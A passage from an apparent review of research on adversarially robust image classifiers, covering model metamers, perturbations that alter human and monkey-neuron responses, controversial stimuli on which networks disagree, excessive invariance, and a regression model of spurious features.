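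Other common measures also failed to predict metamer recognition, so a network can do well on all of them and still discard information that people need. Metamer recognition did not correlate significantly with accuracy on ImageNet-C (−0.16), with accuracy on the altered images that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021 (−0.17), or with how well a network's activations predicted responses in the visual areas of monkeys' brains.

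### Invariances that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and they recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 stages of different image networks, the metamers that people recognised most often were generally the ones that other networks did too.

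Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. The task does not require ignoring it, since other networks learn the same task without doing so. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities rather than replace them with new ones, because other networks find the metamers of adversarially trained networks easier to recognise.

Each person might also have peculiar invariances that other people don't share, in which case the failures would not distinguish networks from people. Nobody can check this directly, because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal activations. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiar invariances in networks, so a system can recognise objects without them. This makes such invariances less likely in human vision but does not rule them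 out.

If metamers are unrecognisable because of the peculiarities of single networks, matching several networks at once should help, because the image must then preserve whatever any of them uses. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching between networks every few steps while adjusting the image. They used one group of four standard convolutional networks and another of three robust ones. In both groups, metamers matched at 80% of the networks' depth stayed recognisable to other networks, whose average accuracy was about 42%, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments.

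That the standard group succeeded without any adversarial training supports the explanation. But Lukas and colleagues ran no trials with people. They relied on other networks and on automatic measures of image quality, and these can disagree. A group of robust vision transformers produced images that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified. The agreement between people and networks that Feather and colleagues found came from metamers of single networks, and it may not hold for images optimized to satisfy several. (*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs instead of pictures.)

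### Early layers

Early stages do best in the recognition test because their metamers are nearly copies of the photograph, but they do less well on a different test. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to change the activations of a robust ResNet-50 at an early, a middle or a late layer. They summarised these activations with Gram matrices, as style transfer does for texture. Eight people saw an original and an altered image for 200 milliseconds each, away from the centre of their gaze, and then said which of the two a third image matched. The program made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, to find the smallest change each person could reliably notice.

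When an alteration targeted the early layer, the image had to change more before people noticed, by all four of the study's measures of image difference. The early layer thus responds to differences that people tend to miss. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in its early layers than in its late ones.

This is compatible with the results of Feather and colleagues, because the two tests detect opposite faults. People recognize metamers less well when a network ignores something that people need, while Kamao and colleagues measured how readily people notice something that the network registers. An early layer can pass the first test by keeping nearly all the information in a photograph, yet still give much more weight than people do to fine differences in texture. The experiment included no standard network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training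 made the early layers more or less like human vision.

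## Perturbations from robust networks that change what people see

In the metamer test, people look at images that a network cannot tell apart. Adversarial attacks allow the opposite test, by altering an image until the network gives a different answer. If the network uses the same features as people, people's answers should change too. Attacks on standard networks have had only slight effects on people, but attacks on robust networks can make most people report seeing a different animal.

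### Hurried viewers and slight biases

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations affect people's choices when they see an image only briefly. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast masks, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Each perturbation had to mislead ten standard networks at once, some of which first blurred the image roughly as the eye does. It could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

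Visible noise might cause errors just by degrading the image. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also tested each perturbation upside down, which preserves its strength but removes nearly all its effect on networks. People made more errors with the upright version. In another test, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target class more often than chance, so the perturbation had biased them toward it. People with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

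Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much weaker perturbations. People saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette altered toward "cat" and the same omelette altered toward "truck", and were asked to pick the more cat-like one or, in other blocks of trials, the more truck-like one. Their choices shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the less distorted picture. The bias was reliable but tiny. When no pixel value changed by more than 2, people chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations chose the matching version 85.3% of the time.

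Researchers disagree about how much agreement between people and networks means. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a network would give an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for details such as the answer choices, and much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Any experiment that offers only a few answers is open to this objection.

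### Robust networks as guides

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust artificial neural networks (ANNs) to make the perturbations. They attacked four ResNet-50s, which they called guides: a standard one and three robust ones trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The pictures came from Restricted ImageNet, whose nine categories are dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

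Disruption attacks raised the guide's loss on the correct label, as the attacks in adversarial training do, while targeting attacks lowered its loss on a chosen label, such as "frog" for a picture of a dog. Both ran for up to 2,000 steps and allowed perturbations far larger than those in training.

The 119 participants did the experiment online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, a blank screen followed for another 200, and then nine labelled buttons appeared in random positions. The experiment used no mask, and participants could take as long as they wanted to answer. To correct for inattention, Gaziv and colleagues included trials showing a plain blue circle or triangle and used errors on these to estimate how often each person answered at random.

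The standard network's perturbations had almost no effect on people's answers, even at an ℓ2 size of 30. With the guide trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers at that size no longer matched the original category. But if the attack had only made the animal unrecognisable, people guessing among the nine buttons would have chosen a category other than the original 8 times out of 9, or 89% of the time. This result therefore shows that the original animal was effectively gone, but not that people saw another one.

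With targeted perturbations of size 30, people reported the chosen target 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. The method also worked on pictures unlike those in the training set. The rate was 55% for photographs collected from the internet and social media, and 70% when the attack started from random noise, although the pictures made from noise looked unconvincing for some categories.

The guide given adversarial training with a budget of 3 affected people much more than the one with a budget of 1, but the guide with a budget of 10 disrupted their answers less at any given perturbation size. Guides trained with the ℓ∞ norm also produced weaker targeted effects.

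People were also harder to disrupt than the networks. Nobody can compute an attack on a person directly, so the fair comparison is with a second network, trained the same way as the guide but from a different random start. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this second network.

### Is size 30 small?

A perturbation of size 30, which Gaziv and colleagues describe as small, is ten times the maximum size used to train their most effective guide model. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, it changes each pixel value by about 20 on the scale of 0 to 255. For comparison with 30, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and the largest possible difference is 388. One reason to call 30 small is that random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising objects, but this is a lenient standard because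 most of the noise's effects cancel out.

The ℓ2 norm also allows a perturbation to be concentrated in one place. If two photographs differ by 130 and the difference is spread evenly over the picture, replacing a fraction p of one with the matching part of the other produces a change of 130 × √p. A change of 30 can therefore replace about 5% of the picture, or a square 52 pixels wide, which is large enough to hold a small frog. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, cite a demonstration by Tramèr and colleagues that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget above 20 can change people's answers by pasting in a new object.

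Two comparisons show that the size of the perturbations alone does not explain the result. Fading a picture toward a photograph of the target category, up to the same size limit, left people's answers at the baseline. The standard network's perturbations, under the same limit, had no targeted effect. The robust network evidently produced far more effective changes within that limit. Neither comparison tests pasting a well-chosen small animal into the picture, though, so it remains unclear how much better the robust network's perturbations are than edits a person could make by hand.

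The altered pictures do seem, to a large extent, to contain the new animal. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so hurry does not explain the answers. Elsayed and colleagues could call an answer a mistake because people with more time still saw the original object. But if most people see a frog in an altered picture of a dog, "frog" is arguably the right answer.

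This weakens the argument by Gaziv and colleagues that human vision is much less stable than researchers had assumed. A person who sees a frog in one of their altered pictures, which they call "wormholes", is not showing much instability if the attack has drawn a frog. The result still supports the conclusion that robust networks have more human-like features, because adversarial training taught the guide network to resist changes up to size 3 but did not require larger changes to look like animals.

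### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The objection about size has less force for CIFAR-10, where attacks can change what a picture shows without exceeding the size limit used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% accuracy under attacks within that limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

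On average, the three people labelled about 64% of these images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 images right, as the network had. Under that assumption, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%.

An image counted as invalid if fewer than two of the four labellers gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. There were 727 such images. Some had become ambiguous, with no clear object left. In 39% of them, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal.

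If some attacked images no longer match their labels, a classifier that judged images exactly as people do would score about 90% on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted a formula to the results, and found that accuracy under attack should also level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Leaving out the images that no longer match their labels raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

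The human figure is rough. All three labellers belonged to the research team, and they had misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before the attack, so the attack did not cause every invalid image. The ceiling also depends on the network, because each attack is made for a particular one. A standard network misclassifies images after changes that people hardly notice, so attacks on it should produce few invalid images. As networks become more robust, attacks have to change what people see to succeed, which makes the test less fair to the network.

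Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images. Since these images keep their original labels, the network has to learn, for example, to label an image "horse" when people would call it a deer. Training with too large a perturbation budget could therefore push a network's category boundaries away from those of people.

### Neurons in the visual cortex

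Experiments on monkeys test robust networks against the brain itself. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of a macaque. This area is the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, and each electrode picks up a small cluster of neurons. They measured how far the worst perturbation they could find would change a site's response:

sensitivity = average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

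Here r is the site's response and σ is how much that response normally varies across photographs. Dividing by σ puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

Guo and colleagues attacked the neurons by fitting a robust ResNet-50 to the recordings and attacking the fitted network. They showed the monkey the altered pictures, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated this over six days. The perturbations changed the responses of units in a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten times their normal variation. The neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive, and units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neural sites. The attack on the neurons relied on an imperfect model, so their true sensitivity can only be higher.

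Yet people do not notice such changes. In a separate test, they detected perturbations of size 1 only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But a perturbation slightly larger than 2.5 was enough, on average, to make a site respond as strongly to its least preferred category as to its favourite. At size 10, the site responded much more strongly than it normally did to its favourite, but the picture usually did not look like that category.

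Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that fragile neurons do not imply fragile perception. The brain may represent a category in the joint activity of many neurons, so a change that drives one site to an extreme may leave the overall pattern intact. They assume that the monkey would still have recognised the objects, which the experiment did not test. If they are right, matching the sensitivity of single neurons is weak evidence that a network sees as people do.

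In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control several neural sites at once. They recorded the responses of about ten sites to thousands of photographs and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses overnight. The next day they showed photographs altered to raise one site's activity and leave the others unchanged. In three examples from one group of seven sites, the targeted site's activity rose by 3.5 to 5.4 times its normal variation, while the other sites changed little. For more complicated patterns across ten sites, the intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects.

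The network predicted stronger and more precise effects than the monkeys showed, but this doesn't necessarily mean its features are wrong. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues also fitted the model to units from their own network in place of the monkey, and the precision was still five times lower than predicted. Errors in the fitting could therefore account for much of the gap. The altered photographs looked almost unchanged, but nobody tested what the monkeys saw in them.

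None of this shows that the network has to be robust. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. The two predicted the responses of many face-selective sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex to new photographs almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, ranging from changes meant to lower a site's response to changes meant to raise it. The correlation between intended and actual responses averaged 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one in one monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in a second. The robust network's pictures emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's emphasised hair and fur.

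The comparison covered only five sites in each monkey, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a study of five macaques and ten networks, in which images from adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers were the ones that consistently steered neurons as intended. These images looked more "shape-like" and those from the other networks more "texture-like", though this was a judgement by eye.

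In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why two networks can predict neurons equally well but steer them so differently. A model fitted to a neuron gives each of the network's features a weight. Suppose the neuron responds only to a coarse feature, which varies by about 10 from one photograph to the next, and the model correctly gives it a weight of 1. The model also wrongly gives a weight of 3 to a fine-grained feature that varies by only 0.1. On ordinary photographs this mistake shifts the prediction by about 0.3, which is negligible beside 10. But an attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it changes the fine feature three times as much as the coarse one, and nine tenths of the squared change has no effect on the neuron. Wang, Prince and colleagues report that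 the networks that fail at control do tend to add fine detail that has little effect on neurons. Adversarial training would make this mistake less likely, since it discourages a network from responding strongly to faint detail.

### Overlap without identity

The same reasoning helps to explain what transfer to people can show. As a first approximation, a perturbation δ made for a network changes a person's judgement by

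effect on the person ≈ ‖δ‖ × s × cos φ

Here s is how sensitive the person is to changes in the direction that affects them most, and φ is the angle between that direction and the one the attack follows. If people and the network were equally sensitive, a twofold gap like the one Gaziv and colleagues measured would mean that cos φ is about 0.5. That would be a very large overlap, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Even so, only a quarter of the perturbation's squared length would affect the person. The approximation is crude for changes as large as 30, and people who were half as sensitive in exactly the same direction would produce the same gap. In either case, perturbations can transfer strongly to people even when the network's features are far from identical to theirs.

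An attack also cannot reveal features that people use and the network lacks. It only strengthens the features that the network uses for "frog", and people confirm that these look like a frog. If a network recognised frogs by green skin and bulging eyes alone, the attack would produce pictures with green skin and bulging eyes, and people who had to choose among nine animals would probably press "frog". Other tests can reveal missing features. People still fail to recognise many late-stage metamers of robust networks, and robust networks classify some images differently from one another, so they cannot all match people.

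Failed transfer is equally hard to interpret. Wang, Prince and colleagues report that some networks that could not steer neurons with their own pictures could still predict which pictures from other networks would work. Such a network must contain at least some of the relevant features, but its attacks exploit others that the brain does not share. The same may be true of people and standard networks. An attack on a standard network exploits the faint patterns that change its output most easily, which people ignore, even if the network also has features that people would recognise. If so, adversarial training could produce much of the transfer to people just by making networks less sensitive to those patterns, without teaching them many new human-like features.

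## Images on which robust networks disagree

A perturbation made with a robust network can change what people see even if the network shares only some of their features. Images on which networks disagree allow a stricter test of how closely a network's features match people's. If one network classifies a picture as a lion with high confidence and another classifies it as a race car with high confidence, at most one can match what people see. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) introduced that name for such images and used them to compare networks with people.

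### Why disagreement is informative

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether a network uses the same features as people. Golan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. In their example, pets are photographed with phones and wild animals with professional cameras, so the network could agree with people on nearly every test photograph without using any feature that people use. Artificial images can remove this correlation between camera and animal.

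Adversarial examples also expose such differences, but an attack normally assumes that the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. This assumption fails when the change is large, as with the altered dogs that most people call frogs. Controversial stimuli do not require this assumption, because the two networks disagree and at least one must be wrong whatever people answer. Both can be wrong, as with an image Kriegeskorte describes in *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview with Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. One model classifies the image as a 3 and another as a 7, while people see nothing in it.

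To make an image that network A assigns to category a and network B to category b, the researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels to raise a score:

score = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Here p_A(a) is the probability network A gives that category a is present. Suppose A gives 95% to "7" and 10% to "3", while B gives 80% to "3" and 5% to "7". The four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, so the score is the smallest of them, 0.80. The score is high only if each network gives a high probability to its own category and a low probability to the other network's category.

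### Standard and robust networks on small images

Golan and colleagues compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, including three standard networks and two robust ResNet-50s. They made 20 controversial images for each of the 21 pairs of classifiers, mixed them with 60 ordinary test images, and repeated the experiment with a new set of controversial images. Sixty people rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present, from 0% to 100%. In pilot runs, some people gave 0% to every image that did not look natural, so the researchers told participants to give a category at least 25% if the image contained any hint of it.

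The table shows how closely each classifier's probabilities correlated with the ratings of individual people. It leaves out a simple classifier that compares pixels directly and did badly on both kinds of image.

| Classifier | Error rate on CIFAR-10 | Correlation, controversial images | Correlation, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 4.4% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Wide ResNet | 6.2% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
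| Predictive coding network | 6.7% | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 13.0% | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (ℓ2, 1) | 18.4% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Joint Energy Model | 9.7% | 0.35 | 0.83 |

On the controversial images, the robust networks predicted people's ratings much better than the standard ones did. When a standard network and a robust one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. On ordinary images the standard networks predicted the ratings better, probably in large part because the robust networks make two to four times as many mistakes on those images.

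Networks can also get this benefit without adversarial training. The Joint Energy Model, which learns both which images are likely to occur and which label fits them, did as well as the robust networks on controversial images and better on ordinary ones. Still, no classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average rating of the other participants did.

The benefit was less consistent in a similar experiment with handwritten digits. A robust network trained with the ℓ2 norm reached a correlation of 0.57 on the controversial images, but one trained with the ℓ∞ norm reached only 0.46, within the range of the four standard networks (0.43 to 0.50).

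### Robust networks against one another

When both networks in a pair were robust, the resulting image often showed nothing that people could recognise. A network that calls such an image a lion differs from people, but it was trained only to tell lions from other objects, not from meaningless patterns. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore looked for disagreements among images that contain object-like forms.

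They used four robust ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four had trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Instead of adjusting pixels, the researchers adjusted the input to BigGAN, the image generator. This input consisted of 128 numbers that vary the picture and two that set the mixture of the two target categories, say lion and race car. The search minimized

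loss = −log p_A(a) − log p_B(b)

If each network assigns its target category a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.21. If one assigns 99% and the other 30%, the loss is about 1.21, so the loss is low only when both probabilities are high.

The search used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, with up to 500 rounds per run. In each round, it draws 22 candidate inputs from a normal distribution, generates a picture from each, computes their losses, and then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the better candidates. The method needs only the classifiers' output probabilities, so a network cannot appear more human-like just because its gradients are hard to follow.

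The four classifiers form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign the two classifiers in a pair different target categories from the eight available. Reznik and colleagues ran the search at least eight times for each combination of pair and targets and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people each judged 168 images without a time limit, so each image had ten judges. The judges chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

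The table shows how often different predictors matched a participant's choice.

| Predictor | Agreement with a participant |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images built to set it against another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on images built from the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| Another participant, on all images | 81.3% (mean) |
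| Majority of the other nine participants, on images built to target a given classifier | 85.0% to 86.8% |

### Where the 50% comes from

The near-chance result in the top row follows partly from the design. Suppose eight of the ten judges call an image a lion and two call it a race car. The classifier that answers "lion" matches eight judges and the other matches two, so together they average 50%, as they would for any other split. Each classifier was in three of the six pairs and so was tested on 504 images. Apart from small differences in weighting, the four rates (48.6%, 49.3%, 50.8% and 51.3%) must therefore average 50%, whether the classifiers are all very human-like or all very poor.

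None of the four classifiers was much closer to people than the others. The most uneven of the six contests ended 57.9% to 42.1%. The experiment could have detected a larger gap. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with a realistic amount of variation, that classifier agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on images built to target it.

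The arithmetic does not apply to a score that also accounts for confidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no correspondence, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. All four models scored well below the maximum that people's agreement with one another would allow.

The search also makes the classifiers look worse than they would on a random sample of generated pictures. A single run can test 11,000 candidates, so two classifiers that agreed with people on almost every picture might still disagree on the images it finds. The comparison with the human majority is uneven because nobody searched for images on which two participants would disagree. Two people would also average 50% on images selected to make them disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell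 whether individual people have similar weaknesses.

Ambiguity does not explain the result, though. On images that all ten people put in the same category, the four classifiers' agreement rates still lay between 45.3% and 54.5%. For each of these images, one of the two classifiers contradicted all ten people. Agreement was also near 50% on answers that people marked as certain, although those answers matched the majority of the other people's answers about 93% of the time.

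### Seventeen networks that did not shape the images

The 17 other classifiers provide a fairer comparison with the participants, because the search used neither group's answers to make or select the images. Reznik and colleagues took these classifiers from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, leaving out two of their original four, along with five models closely related to those two.

On average, these classifiers agreed with a participant on 67.3% of the images, while two participants agreed on 81.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the classifiers were a little over half as far above chance as people were. Pairs of the 17 classifiers agreed on an average of 67.2% of the images, so robust networks agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with people.

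The selection probably still affects the results. Each image is one on which two robust classifiers disagree, and many of the 17 have the same kinds of architecture as the original four, so pictures that mislead one Swin transformer may well mislead another. Agreement would therefore be higher than 67.3% on ordinary pictures.

Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often. However, all 17 are among the most robust available, with accuracies between 42% and 64% under one standard attack, and a sample this small could miss a moderate correlation. The result suggests that leaderboard rank is a poor guide to how human-like a classifier's answers are, but it does not show how robust networks compare with fragile ones.

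Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks, so their experiment cannot show whether adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to people. The CIFAR-10 results of Golan and colleagues suggest that it can. The title of Reznik and colleagues' paper claims only that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories, and the results from the 17 classifiers support that. Reznik and colleagues also point out that they studied a single norm and budget, that the classifiers had different training recipes, and that they had only one trained copy of each.

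### Changes that a network should not ignore

Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near the training photographs. Networks can therefore meet this constraint equally well but differ in how they classify more distant images, such as BigGAN's mixtures of lions and race cars.

The constraint can be wrong even close to a training image. The metamer experiments show that networks can ignore changes they should respond to. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already found, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's hidden activations.

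Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that adversarial training can make this fault worse. In one of their examples, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 from the MNIST digit dataset makes people see a 5, but a network that has learned to ignore changes of that size still classifies it as a 3.

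The problem comes from measuring changes with a norm. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19. A network whose label stays the same under every change up to that size must label the pineapple a goldfinch. A network with a smaller limit may still change its label after harmless changes beyond that limit, so no single limit avoids both errors. A distance that always placed images of the same category closer together than images of different categories would solve this, but it would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to classify every image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

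Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST digits and, for each, looked for the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then moved each digit toward that neighbour within a fixed limit. Forty people labelled samples of the results. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit for 21 of the 100 images. On images where people's answer had changed, a standard network gave the new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained adversarially with the same limit never did.

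A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not prevent such disagreements either. One network was proven to keep the correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any change up to 0.4. A member of the research team edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network agreed with people's labels on only 12% of them. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label is still correct even when the edited image shows another digit.

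Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can learn such a rule and still do well on ordinary tests. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, but a different digit can have just as many. Such features are too robust, the opposite of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Shifting and rotating the digits during adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than a standard network.

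These budgets are about 20 times as large as the 4/255 used to train Reznik and colleagues' classifiers. A change of 4/255 will rarely turn a lion into a race car, so excessive invariance within the training budget is unlikely to explain much of their result. Smaller budgets can also do harm, however. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit networks trained with budgets below 0.1 missed more changes of category than a standard network did.

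ImageNet networks are also insensitive to some changes far outside their perturbation budgets. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) moved a photograph of a goose step by step toward one of a Scottish terrier, removing from each step the part that would alter the network's confidence. The final picture looked almost exactly like the terrier, but a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one both still classified it as a goose with high confidence. With robust networks, faint traces of the starting photograph sometimes remained visible. The final picture is also an adversarial example made from the terrier, so it shows excessive sensitivity as much as excessive invariance.

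This can be reconciled with the metamer experiments, in which adversarial training removed some of a network's peculiar invariances. Those experiments allowed changes of any size and matched a whole stage of activations, while Tramèr and colleagues examined small changes and only the final answer. Adversarial training can make a network less likely to respond to static as it would to a photograph and more likely to give the same answer after a few strokes turn a 3 into a 5.

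### How much image space a category covers

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the full range of images that a network accepts for each category. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network gave a category more than 90% probability, and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied:

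dimension = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Here λ_j is the variance of the images along direction j. If 10 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the dimension is 100 / 10 = 10. The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for photographs of one category. Across 18 networks, those with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate under attack, but even the most robust networks accepted a far wider range of images than the photographs cover.

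The size of this gap is hard to interpret because people also recognise cats in drawings, and in photographs with grain added in any of thousands of directions. The measurement shows that a network can confidently assign the same class to images that vary in nearly every possible direction, many of which look like noise to people. This leaves many images outside ordinary photographs on which two robust networks could disagree.

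### Are more human-like networks more robust?

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) measured the accuracy of 118 networks under AutoAttack. The networks had scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing networks with brain recordings and human behaviour that also includes engineering tests such as recognising distorted images.

Average benchmark scores predicted robustness poorly. The average for brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the differences in accuracy under attack, and the average for engineering tests for at most 27%. The average for human behaviour accounted for 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the stronger ones, where many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

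Some individual benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robustness, including three based on cue-conflict images. Networks that chose the shape category more often on these images tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues describe these three benchmarks as measures of texture preference, but the scores rise with the number of shape answers. Two benchmarks that compare networks' responses to texture images with those of early visual areas also correlated strongly with robustness.

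The study provides little evidence about the effects of adversarial training. Its strongest attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet, and only a few of the 118 networks were adversarially trained. Those few could still account for much of the link between shape bias and robustness, since adversarial training raises both.

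## Backgrounds: where adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

Adversarial training uses perturbations too small to turn a lake into a meadow, so most backgrounds remain usable as features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can even make networks rely more on backgrounds and other spurious features. They support this with a mathematical model and tests on twenty robust networks.

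### A model with core and spurious features

The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number Y by multiplying each feature in X by a weight and adding up the results. Y is generated in the same way, with weights θ_opt, plus some random noise. θ_opt is zero for every spurious feature, so these features have no influence on Y, but they help to predict it because they correlate with the core features.

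An attacker may change the features by any δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. Moayeri and colleagues prove that the average squared error after the worst such change is

L(θ) = c₂ × σ² + (c₁ × σ + ε × ‖θ‖q)²

Here θ is the model's weights, and σ² is the model's average squared error without an attack. The constants are c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. ‖θ‖q is the dual norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ2 attack, this is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and for an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values.

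The proof starts from a single prediction with error e. The attack can move the prediction by at most ε × ‖θ‖q in either direction. The attacker picks the direction that makes the error larger, so its size grows from |e| to |e| + ε × ‖θ‖q. Squaring this gives

e² + 2 × |e| × ε × ‖θ‖q + ε² × ‖θ‖q²

The average of e² is σ². Features and noise are normally distributed in the model, so the average of |e| is c₁ × σ. Substituting these two averages and rearranging gives the formula.

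Adversarial training thus adds a penalty on large weights, and the norm determines whether spreading the weights over more features reduces that penalty. Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Without an attack, the optimal weights are (1, 0). The noise has standard deviation 0.1, and ε is 0.5. The table compares the best weights that use only the core feature with weights that use both.

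| Weights (core, spurious) | Error without attack | Loss under ℓ2 attack | Loss under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| (0.7, 0.25) | 0.028 | 0.264 | 0.379 |
| (0.7, 0.083), spurious feature three times as large | 0.028 | 0.245 | 0.285 |

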